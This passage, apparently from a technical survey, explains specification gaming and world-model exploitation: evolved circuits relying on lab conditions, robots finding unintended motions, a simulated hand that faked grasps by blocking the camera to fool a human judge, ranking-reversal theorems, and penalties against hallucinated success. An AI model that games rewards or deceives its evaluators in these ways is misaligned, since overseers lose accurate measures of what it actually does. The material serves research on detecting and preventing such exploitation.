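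Some of the oscillators kept going until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Unplugging it apparently caused a tiny disturbance that reached the circuits despite the laboratory's good power supplies and filters. The oscillators did not need the iron, because they worked whether it was on or off once they were loaded again. They failed when Bird and Layzell set the switches in a different order during loading. They seem to have depended on some starting condition, such as a charge left in a particular place, that the usual order of switching created and the disturbance destroyed.

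The successful oscillators also depended on their individual transistors. Swapping these for others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Bird and Layzell built a simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance they expected in the real circuits, but the simulated oscillators did not oscillate. A search that relied on this simulation would have discarded working circuits, which is the opposite of the error a physics engine can make when it gives a high score to a design that would fail in reality.

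### Robots that found another way

Robot arms can also use an effect that their designers overlooked. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, Ecarlat and colleagues wanted an arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution for each of many different outcomes. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box. Instead, the search found a way to grasp it. The arm pushed the box towards its own base, moved the gripper in close and swept it quickly across the table. The impact forced the fingers apart and wedged the box between them, so the arm could carry it to many places.

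The designers had disabled the motor that opened the fingers and assumed that this also prevented grasping. But the fingers could still move if something pushed them hard enough, and the task did not limit the force of the impact. On a real robot, repeated blows like this might damage the gripper.

Moriarty and Miikkulainen made a similar discovery by accident in 1996. They were evolving neural networks to move a simulated arm called OSCAR-6 to a point in mid-air, and after a change to the simulator the search took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they found that a bug had switched off its main motor, so it could not turn its base towards distant targets. The arm still reached them by repeatedly turning its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round through the inertia of the moving part.

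This depends on friction at the base. Without it, the slow turn away and the fast movement would rotate the base equally far in opposite directions, and the arm would end up where it started. With some friction, the base can stay still during a slow turn but rotate when the arm stops suddenly. Whether a real OSCAR-6 could do the same would depend on how stiff its unpowered joint was. The arm, and probably the gripper, existed only in simulation, so although the physical principles are real, nobody has shown that these movements would work on a machine.

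A robot can appear on camera to complete a task without actually doing it. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects using a reward learned from a person's choices. The person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to success. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

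This works because a camera image, whether real or simulated, records the direction of a point but not its distance. In a simple camera with focal length F, a point x to the side of the centre line, y above it and z away appears on the image at

(Fx/z, Fy/z).

A claw 8 cm to the side and 80 cm away therefore appears at the same sideways position as an object 10 cm to the side and 1 metre away, although they are about 20 cm apart. The researchers solved this problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A second camera at right angles to the first would have shown the gap and probably helped too, but training might then have led the claw to a position that looked right from both cameras.

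### The conditions under which these solutions work

A simulator exploit stops working when the designer corrects the simulated physics or builds the real machine. Sims's twitching swimmers, for example, would have made little progress in real water. Thompson's tone detector, however, did the task he set on a real chip. A perfect simulation of that chip would give the detector the same high score, so it would not have revealed that the detector depended on one region of silicon. Thompson found this dependence by testing the detector in other regions and at other temperatures.

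A solution of this kind can still fail to do what the designer wanted. The tone detector performed its task, but the radio circuits gamed their specification using real physics. They produced a real voltage at a real frequency, but Layzell wanted a circuit that could generate the signal itself. In a room without computers, they would have had nothing to amplify. The camera trick took place in a simulation and did not depend on an error in the simulated physics. Because a flat image loses depth, the agent could fool the human judge without grasping any object.

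In each case the search did not select for solutions that would work elsewhere. If every test takes place on one chip, on one bench and at roughly one temperature, a circuit that depends on those conditions scores as well as one that does not. The dependent circuit may also be easier to find, because it can use more physical effects. Bird and Layzell compare this to living things, which often become efficient specialists in stable environments and generalists where conditions vary. Thompson proposed varying the conditions by testing each circuit on several chips at once.

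Testing under varied conditions can remove a circuit's dependence only on the conditions that vary. The temperature in Thompson's laboratory varied by 10 °C during the weeks of the experiment, and the circuit worked across exactly that range, although he had not planned this. If the computers that supplied the radio signal stayed on throughout Layzell's runs, no amount of testing in that room would have penalized a circuit that needed them.

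### Efficient designs from unplanned physics

The same freedom that produces these dependences can also produce good designs, which was the reason for the experiments. Thompson argues that human engineers restrict circuits mainly so that they can understand them. They divide a circuit into parts, limit how the parts affect each other and use a clock to keep them in step. Without these restrictions, an engineer would need equations for the electrical behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit, which is impractical. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a measurement of how well the circuit works, so it can use interactions that a designer would have to suppress.

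The tone detector distinguished two tones using 32 cells and no outside components. Thompson thought it reasonable to say that a human designer would need much more silicon, but admitted that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong. He did not run a direct comparison. A fair one would also have to include what it would take to make the circuit work on other chips and at other temperatures, which conventional design rules largely ensure.

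The search built a radio sensor out of circuit tracks and a switch, although nobody had given the motherboard one. Bird and Layzell argue that this is practically impossible in a simulation, because a programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit. A simulation could produce a radio only if someone had thought to include radio waves, and the sensor would then be less of a discovery.

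They know of only one earlier device that built its own sensors in this way. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put electrodes into a dish of iron salt solution and passed a current between them, which made fine threads of iron grow and dissolve. He rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, so the threads responsible could grow. He trained one dish in about half a day to distinguish sounds of 50 Hz and 100 Hz, although it had started with nothing resembling an ear. The threads were sensitive to vibration, temperature, magnetism and chemistry, and Pask did not have to choose in advance which of these the dish would use.

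In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues compare an ordinary adaptive robot to someone who makes new words from a fixed alphabet, and a device that grows its own sensors to someone who adds new letters. They accept that restricting the search would make evolved circuits more robust, but it would also remove the chance of finding a new kind of sensor.

Unplanned solutions can also be robust. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers on real two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to steer by comparing two light sensors, which requires a delicate balance between the wheels. Many of the evolved robots instead spun in circles that drifted towards the light. This looked inefficient, but it kept working at high speeds, where the textbook method could not correct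 its course quickly enough. The spinning robots were also less likely to get stuck in corners and less sensitive to small hardware differences between robots.

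## How errors in a model of physics reverse the ranking of policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a general theory of model exploitation, which occurs when a model ranks two policies in the wrong order. The theory compares two transition models, usually reality and either a hand-written simulator or a learned world model.

### A walk, a trot and two models

The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the discounted reward it earns on average. Its visit count F(s, a) is the average number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way. The two are linked by

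J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where R is the reward and the sum runs over all states and actions. An error in the physics changes the visit counts, and an error in the objective changes R.

Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, for a given reward and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Suppose a robot starts each step either upright or fallen, and once it falls it never gets up. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it starts upright. One policy always walks and the other always trots. In reality, walking is safe and each step of trotting carries a 1 per cent risk of a fall, but the simulator swaps these risks. With a discount factor γ of 10/11, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 11 steps.

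The real walk earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 11 with γ = 10/11. For the trot, γ is also multiplied by the 0.99 chance of staying up at each step. Since 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9, the trot's value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Policy and model | Visits upright | Visits fallen | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, reality | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Trot, reality | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Walk, simulator | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Trot, simulator | 11 | 0 | 11 |

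The simulator is off by at most one percentage point on any single step, yet it ranks the wrong gait higher. With the same error and a discount factor of 0.99, the trot is worth about 50 in reality, compared with 100 for the walk.

### Why almost any error produces a reversal

This simulator was wrong about what separates the two gaits, but a much smaller error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose walking is worth 10 and shuffling 0 in both reality and another simulator, while trotting is worth 6 in reality and 7 in the simulator. The three gaits rank in the same order in both. Now consider a policy that chooses a gait at random at the start of each trial and keeps it throughout, walking with probability 0.65 and shuffling otherwise. Its expected value is 6.5 in both cases, so it ranks above trotting in reality but below it in the simulator.

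Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) used this argument for errors in the reward in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies it to errors in the physics. Some pair of policies will reverse order unless each policy falls at exactly the same point between the worst and the best in both models.

A robot that tosses a coin at the start has to remember the result. Most trained policies are stationary, which means that they choose an action from the present state alone. The main theorem covers these policies too, and uses three terms:

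- A model is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value.
- Two models are equivalent if they rank every pair of policies alike, including ties.
- A set of policies contains an open subset if it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it.

On any set of policies that contains an open subset, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent models is exploitable, meaning that the models rank some two policies in opposite orders. Non-equivalence alone does not guarantee such a reversal. A simulator could differ from reality only by giving equal values to policies whose real values differ, and it would then never rank a worse policy above a better one. The theorem rules this case out for non-trivial models on such sets.

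In the proof, a policy is a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. Each model's value has a gradient, the direction in which that value rises fastest. Suppose a robot can adjust its probability of trotting on flat floor, p, and on a ramp, q. Near its present policy, the real value rises by 1 per unit of either probability, while the simulated value rises by 1 per unit of p and 0.9 per unit of q. Trotting more in either place therefore raises both values.

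If the robot lowers p by 0.095 and raises q by 0.1, its real value changes by −0.095 + 0.1 = +0.005, but its simulated value changes by −0.095 + 0.09 = −0.005. The old and new policies therefore form a reversed pair. Lowering p reduces value and raising q increases it in both reality and simulation, but the simulation gives q less weight relative to p.

A trade like this exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions. If they point in opposite directions, any small step along one of them lowers the other value. The step must be small because a gradient describes only small changes. Since the subset is open, a small enough step also keeps the new policy inside it.

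In the remaining case, the gradients point the same way wherever neither is zero. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so a relation that holds on a small patch of the policy space extends to the whole space. Policies with equal value under one model form a connected surface, and because the gradients are parallel, the other model's value is also constant on that surface. Each value is therefore an increasing function of the other, which makes the models equivalent, and the theorem excludes equivalent models.

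### Near-optimal policies

Reversals can affect even good policies that a competent search might return. The policies within any fixed margin of the best contain an open subset, because a small change in a policy's probabilities changes its value only slightly. So do nearly deterministic policies, such as those that take their most likely action at least 99 per cent of the time.

If the robot in the first example trots with probability p at each step, the policy's real value is 11/(1 + 0.1p) and its simulated value is 11/(1 + 0.1(1 − p)). Policies whose real value is within 0.1 of the best have p up to about 0.09, and among these the simulator still gives higher values to those that trot more.

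Reversals within this group reduce the real value by at most 0.1, which might be acceptable, but the designer can't identify the group without knowing the real values. The policies that score within 0.1 of the best in the simulator have p above about 0.91, and they are the worst in reality.

### How it compares with reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues proved a theorem of the same form about reward hacking. If a set of policies contains an open subset, any two non-trivial, non-equivalent reward functions rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. Their proof relies on a policy's value being linear in the reward, so doubling every reward doubles the value.

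Value is not linear in the physics. At a horizon of 11, raising the risk of a fall from 0 to 1 per cent lowers the trot's value by 1 unit, but raising it from 1 to 2 per cent lowers it by only another 0.83. The gradient proof still works because it compares two value functions regardless of why they differ, so it includes the theorem about rewards as a special case.

A wrong reward with correct physics can reproduce any reversal that wrong physics causes. One such reward is the visit counts of the wrongly preferred policy minus those of the other policy, both taken under real physics. For the trot and the walk, this reward is 10 for trotting while upright, 1 for trotting after a fall and −11 for walking while upright. Under real physics the trot then scores 101 and the walk −121. A designer who knows only that the search preferred the trot therefore cannot tell whether the physics or the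 reward was wrong.

Changing the objective can reverse the ranking of two policies in cases where no error in the physics could. Suppose one objective rewards a robot for showing a green light and another rewards it for showing a red one, whatever state the robot is in. The first objective ranks "always green" above "always red", and the second ranks them in the opposite order. The robot's motion doesn't affect either score, so an error in the physics could not produce this reversal.

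The results differ for finite sets of policies. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, which makes eight policies. If each room is worth 1 but the reward leaves out the kitchen, the reward misses some distinctions but never reverses a pair. If it also leaves out the bedroom, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the two rooms are worth more. Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite set of policies allows either a harmless simplification like the first or a similar change that only creates or breaks ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition their proof needed, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

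This guarantee does not hold in general for transition models, even with that condition. In the counterexample, one policy earns the full reward at every step whatever happens, another earns nothing, and a third falls in between. Every transition model ranks the three policies the same way, so all the models are equivalent. This case is harmless because no simulator could rank these policies incorrectly. The conditions that would restore the guarantee are unknown.

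Researchers can count ranking reversals in a finite set of policies by testing each policy in simulation and in reality. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory in 3D and ran nine navigation policies both in the scanned copy and on a wheeled robot. The simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order. Some policies had learned to slide along walls and cut corners in the simulator, but the real robot stopped when it touched a wall. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, 5 reversals remained.

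A learned simulator can rank policies almost exactly as real tests do. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 across eight robot policies. Counting reversals gives a swap between two nearly equal policies the same weight as a swap between two very different ones. *SimFoundry* (2026) uses a measure that accounts for the size of the real performance gap. For each policy, it takes the largest gap among the pairs that the simulator misorders, then averages these gaps across policies.

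### The simulation lemma

The size of a possible reversal depends on how large a model's error in a policy's value can be. Kearns and Singh proved in 2002 that a model with sufficiently accurate transitions and rewards gives nearly the right value for every policy. They called this the simulation lemma and used it to decide when an exploring agent had visited a state often enough for its estimates to be reliable.

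The usual form of the lemma measures the error in the transitions by δ, the largest total variation distance between the two models. For one state and action, this distance is the most by which the models can disagree about the probability of any event at the next step. In the walk and trot example it is 0.01. If the rewards are correct and lie between 0 and 1, the error in value is at most

γδ/(1 − γ)².

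Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this formula overcounts. It adds the full error δ at every step, as if a robot that had already fallen could fall again. They instead tracked the share of probability on which the two models still agree. At least 1 − δ of that share remains after each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. With δ = 0.01, the models still agree on at least 13 per cent after 200 steps, so they disagree on at most 87 per cent, whereas adding the errors would give 200 per cent.

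Adding up the discounted disagreement over all steps gives their bound. With h for the effective horizon, it is

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

| Effective horizon (δ = 0.01) | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 11 |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 1,000 |

At a horizon of 1,000, the original bound is almost ten times the highest value any policy could earn, so it rules nothing out. Nobody can improve the new bound without further assumptions, because the walk and trot example reaches it exactly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training simulators differently.

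Lobel and Parr also show that a designer who adopts the model's best policy loses at most 2B compared with the policy that is actually best. At a horizon of 11 this limit is 2, and the designer who picks the trot loses 1.

### The safe horizon

Since some reversal is nearly always present, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines when large reversals are impossible. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the gap between the two policies is more than ε in each model. If the walk scores 3 higher than the trot in reality but 0.5 lower in the simulator, the pair does not count as a reversal of size 1.

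For a reversal larger than ε, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. This cannot happen if B is at most ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the effective horizon is at most H, no set of policies contains a reversal larger than ε. For a tolerated reversal of ε = 1 and a model error of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. For a model error of 0.0001, the square root is √40,000 = 200, so H = 101. The last column of the table assumes a robot that acts 50 times a second.

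| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 2 seconds |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 steps | 20 seconds |

A simpler condition is that the effective horizon, h, stays below √(ε/δ). This rule gives 10 and 100 steps for the first two rows, slightly less than the exact formula. To double the horizon, an engineer has to cut the model error to a quarter. The rule also limits the largest reversal to about δh², which is 100δ for a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000δ for 0.99.

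The size of reversal a designer tolerates should depend on the horizon. A reversal of 1 is 9 per cent of the highest possible value at a horizon of 11, but only 1 per cent at a horizon of 100. A designer who can accept a reversal of 10 at a horizon of 100 can allow a model error of about 0.001 instead of 0.0001. If rewards span a wider range than 0 to 1, the tolerance scales with the range.

With a shorter horizon, the agent ignores slow effects such as motor heating, so a ranking that is safe from large reversals over two seconds can still put a gait that fails later at the top.

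*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that a planner with little data can do better by planning over a shorter horizon, even when its policy is judged over the long one. The best planning horizon grows as the data improve. At a shorter horizon, fewer policies can be optimal under some transition model, so errors in the data can mislead the planner in fewer ways. If the agent counts only the immediate reward and there are no ties, just one policy can be optimal. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and at a long enough horizon at least 256 of them can be optimal under some model.

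### Where the guarantees stop

The theorem and the safe horizon assume a finite number of states and actions, but joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Total variation distance also works poorly for ordinary physics engines. Suppose a simulator without randomness predicts that a foot will land at one point, but it lands a millimetre away. The simulator assigns probability 1 to an outcome that has probability 0 in reality, so δ is 1, the largest possible error. The safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is then two steps. Dividing space into cells helps only when the predicted and real positions fall in the same cell.

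δ is the error in the worst state, so one badly simulated collision can determine it even if the engine is accurate everywhere else. Actual reversals can be far smaller than the bound. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the two for pairs of three-state models with a discount factor of 0.9. In one pair with an error of 0.81, the largest reversal was 0.66, while the exact bound allowed 8.79 and the square-root rule allowed 81.

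Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove that an arbitrarily small error can reverse a ranking, while an error of 1 can leave the value of every policy exactly right. A simulator could be completely wrong about which way dust drifts, for example, without affecting any score. They therefore weight each error by how often a policy meets it in reality and how much later reward depends on it. If E(π) is the total for policy π, then

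real advantage ≥ predicted advantage − E(π₁) − E(π₀).

Suppose the simulator predicts that a new gait beats the old one by 3, and E is at most 1 for each gait. The new gait is then better in reality by at least 1, however badly the simulator handles a ramp that the machine never reaches with either gait. To use this test, an engineer has to bound the errors along the path each gait takes in reality, which requires evidence from the real machine.

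A reversed pair can also be harmless. In the coin-toss example, both models rank walking first, so a thorough search in the simulator ends at the best real policy. A weaker search that stopped at the trot would have missed a better policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for rewards, since a reversal may involve a policy that the search is very unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a solution to climate change. In *RENEW* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, who also worked on the exploitation theorem, call exploitation essentially unavoidable for imperfect models but expect it mainly where a model has seen little data.

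## Training inside physics learned from data

A world model learns its physics from recordings, so it is least reliable where the recordings are sparse. Training adjusts its neural network to reduce its average prediction error over the recordings, and the more often a situation occurs in them, the more it influences that average. The network still returns a prediction for a situation missing from the recordings, just as the carbon model returned an energy for atoms at the same point. Errors also build up when the network replaces a simulator, because each prediction becomes the input for the next, and a small error can lead to states that no recording contains.

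A search tends to favour these states even if the model does not overrate them on average. Suppose a designer uses the model to compare 100 gaits. Ninety resemble the recordings and have a real value of 10, and the model's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten are unfamiliar and have a real value of 9, but their errors have a standard deviation of 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest estimate is about 10.25 among the familiar gaits and about 12 among the unfamiliar ones. The search then picks an unfamiliar gait about 95 per cent of the time, although all ten are worse than the familiar ones.

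### The monsters that stopped firing

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

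Two networks learned from recordings of a player that moved at random. The first compressed each frame into 64 numbers. The second, which had a memory of earlier frames, predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained small controllers using these predictions, without running them in the real game.

In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing a single fireball in some of the imagined games. It could also extinguish a fireball that had begun to form by moving a certain way, although the real game has no such rule. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller also received the predicting network's internal memory as an input, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory. Dharna and colleagues write that such an agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

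Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the exploit by making the model more random. Their network gives probabilities for several possible futures, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how often the less likely ones occur. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
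| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A player that moves at random survives for about 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the agents that had nearly perfect scores in the model. At a temperature of 0.10, the agent did not need a trick to survive in the model, because the monsters never fired whatever it did. A common way to apply a temperature τ is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. If the network gives a 10 per cent chance that a monster fires next, a temperature of 0.10 changes the odds against firing from 9 to 1 to 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. A temperature of 1.15 raises the chance of firing to 13 per cent.

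Randomness makes an exploit harder to find because the same movement no longer has the same effect every time. It also makes the imagined game harder than the real one, with erratic fireballs and occasional deaths for no visible reason. With too much randomness, the agent cannot learn. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test agents in the real game to find that a temperature of 1.15 worked best, because scores inside the model were highest at 0.10.

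### Ensembles and short rollouts

Another defence is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same task. They start from different random settings and often learn from different random samples of the recordings. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, so the amount of disagreement is a rough measure of how scarce the data are.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, combined an ensemble with short rollouts, meaning short runs of consecutive predictions. Their method, MBPO, repeats these steps:

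1. The agent acts in the real environment, and the computer stores what happens. (In their tests, the MuJoCo simulator stood in for reality.)
2. The networks learn to predict the next state and reward from the stored data.
3. The computer picks a stored state and predicts k steps ahead from it under the current policy, using a randomly chosen network for each prediction.
4. The policy learns from many of these short rollouts.

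MBPO switches networks at random, so a movement that earns reward only because of one network's error will often fail on the next try. It also starts predictions from states that really occurred and limits how far they run, which leaves them little time to drift. A separate estimate of long-term reward covers whatever follows the last predicted step, so the agent can still pursue distant rewards without the shorter effective horizon that the safe horizon would require.

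On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, single-step rollouts in the learned model gave much of the benefit, and the best schedule lengthened them from 1 step to 15. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on them performed worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. With short rollouts, Hopper's scores in the model closely tracked its scores in the environment, and across the tasks the models tended to underestimate rewards. On the four-legged Ant, model-based policy optimization (MBPO) matched in 300,000 environment steps what a leading method without a model achieved in 3 million.

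Taken literally, Janner and colleagues' worst-case guarantee was best at a rollout length of k = 0, which means not using the model at all. It supported short rollouts only after they measured how the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the model's training data, and found that it grew more slowly with more data.

### Penalties for uncertainty

MBPO keeps collecting data, so the environment can expose a false prediction. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, studied the harder case in which a fixed set of recordings is all the designer will ever have. They subtract a penalty from the reward:

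r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here r is the reward the model predicts for action a in state s, u estimates the model's error there, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that error. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised score in the model cannot exceed its real value.

Suppose all the recordings of the walking and trotting robot show walking, so the model correctly values the walk at 11. It also values the trot at 11 because it predicts that trotting never causes a fall. The real risk of a fall is 1 per cent per step, which makes the trot's real value 10. With an effective horizon of 11 and rewards between 0 and 1, the theory gives λ = 10. An error of 0.01 then lowers the reward by 0.1 per step, so the trot's score falls to 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. This is just below its real value and lower than the walk's score of 11.

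Yu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy π̂ satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λE(π)

for every other policy π, where J is real value and E(π) adds up the discounted error estimates along the path that π takes in the model. For the policy that made the recordings, E should be small, so training should produce something at least about as good.

Nobody knows the true error in practice, so Yu and colleagues estimated it using the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted for the next state. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to set. Their measure also penalises events that are random in reality, such as a slip on loose gravel. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the more common choice, disagreement within the ensemble, which is meant to capture only a lack of data.

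MOPO outscored MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 benchmark datasets. On a scale where an expert scores 100, its largest lead was 63.3 to 9.7. On the remaining dataset, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0, while a policy that copied the recorded actions scored 111.9. Even with the penalty, the robot could go beyond what it had already done. Given recordings of an Ant learning to run straight ahead and a new reward for running at a 30-degree angle, MOPO earned 2,531 points and MBPO earned 14. The best recorded run would have earned 2,312 under the new reward.

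*MOReL* (2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), if the ensemble's predictions for a state and action differ by more than a threshold, the model sends the robot to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the difference as the largest average distance between the next states that any two networks predict. MOPO allows a policy to cross a short uncertain stretch if the reward beyond it is high enough, but MOReL ends the run there.

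Both ideas are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to a learned model for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout in an uncertain region and gives zero reward from then on. This deters an agent only if continuing would have earned it a positive total reward. An agent that receives a negative reward at every step could increase its total by entering the uncertain region, which may be why MOReL adds the large negative reward.

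The networks in an ensemble can also make the same wrong prediction, because they are trained on the same recordings. Singh's recordings contain no falls, so every network trained on them might predict that the robot stays upright, and neither a penalty nor a cut-off based on disagreement would then take effect.

### Grasps that never happened

Many newer world models generate video. In 2026 several teams used them to train vision-language-action models, policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Most of these policies learn by copying demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve them, but it needs far more attempts than a real robot can easily make.

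*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs the attempts in generated video. The policy takes the latest frame and outputs a short sequence of movements, and the video model generates the frames that should follow. A small image classifier then gives a reward of 1 if it classifies the task as complete and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm compares a group of attempts from the same starting scene and makes the movements in the successful ones more likely.

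Jiang and colleagues use the word "hallucination" for a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes. In their main example, the generated video shows the robot grasping an object, but the same attempt fails on the real robot. The classifier receives only the generated frames, so it rewards the false success. Training then makes that way of grasping more common. This moves the policy further from the recorded movements and makes the next video less reliable. During training, success in the video kept rising while success in the test environment lagged behind.

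WoVR has three corrections:

- The video model always receives the first frame of the attempt along with the most recent ones, which keeps objects and background from drifting.
- Some attempts start from recorded frames just before the point where the policy tends to fail, so the model has less to generate before the decisive contact.
- After a first round of training, the improved policy makes new recordings in the real environment, and the video model trains on those as well.

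Jiang and colleagues first tested this on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that stood in for reality. Policies trained on one demonstration per task started at 40.5 per cent success. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in generated video without these corrections, reached 50.9 per cent, and WoVR reached 69.5. On the longest tasks, WMPO stayed at the starting rate of 13.8 per cent, while WoVR reached 35.8. WMPO also uses a different video model, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

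Tests within WoVR separate the effects better. On two groups of tasks, the full method had an average success rate of 82.5 per cent, which fell to 79.7 per cent without the starts near the point of failure. The full method used 1,500 recordings from the original policy and 1,000 from the improved one. When all 2,500 came from the original policy, success averaged 77.5 per cent. Adding 1,000 recordings of the original policy had raised success by less than 2 points, so which policy made the recordings mattered more than how many there were.

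### Long tasks and unreliable frames

Hallucinated success gets worse over long tasks. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a two-armed robot pack a phone, a four-stage task that takes about 70 seconds. When the video model generated the whole task from the start, objects drifted or vanished, and the video showed the robot completing the later stages more often than it really did, by a growing margin. A separate classifier judged each stage, but only from the video.

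They therefore started each imagined attempt from real recorded frames at the beginning of a stage and rewarded the policy for completing that stage. Success depended heavily on how they divided the attempts between stages. With equal numbers for each stage, the robot packed the phone in 75 per cent of real trials. When they instead divided attempts in proportion to how often full attempts reached each stage, the last stage got little practice and success fell to 20 per cent, below the starting policy's 30 per cent.

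Jerky movements also made the video less accurate. Reinforcement learning tries variations by adding random noise to the commands, and independent noise on each command makes the arm shake. Zhou and colleagues instead gave all the commands in a burst the same random shift. On a simulated task with a bottle, this raised success from a fixed set of starting positions from 79 to 93 per cent, while success with independent noise ended at 77 per cent.

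Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, lower the reward when the video looks unreliable. They replayed recorded movements in the video model and compared the generated frames with the real ones for content, depth, motion and image quality. A network learned to predict the combined mismatch as a score H between 0 and 1, without needing the real frames. A separate model judges success and gives a reward R, which becomes

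R̂ = (1 − αH)R,

where α sets the strength of the correction.

Chen and colleagues tested the score on 50 short clips, 18 of which human annotators had marked as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated clip and one without hallucinations, the network ranked them correctly about 94 per cent of the time. A standard measure of image quality was correct only 31 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance, so a sharp picture was no sign that the physics was right.

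The formula reduces the reward for a hallucinated success but does not make it lower than the reward for a failure. With α = 0.3 and H = 0.8, a false success still earns 0.76, while an accurately predicted failure earns 0. MOPO's subtraction could push the same false success below zero. The best value of α also varied between groups of LIBERO tasks. With α = 0.3, success on one group rose from 69.2 to 77.2 per cent. On another, it fell from 64.0 to 61.6 per cent with α = 0.3 but rose to 66.2 with α = 1. As with the temperature in Doom, finding the right setting required tests outside the model.

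The table gives success rates on real robots. "Uncorrected" means WMPO for WoVR, attempts generated from the start of the task for WoVR+, and training without the score H for HaWMPO.

| Method and test | Starting policy | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR, Franka arm, three tasks | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| WoVR, Piper arm, three tasks | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |
| WoVR+, phone packing | 30% | 55% | 75% |
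| HaWMPO, G1 humanoid, two tasks | 67.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% |

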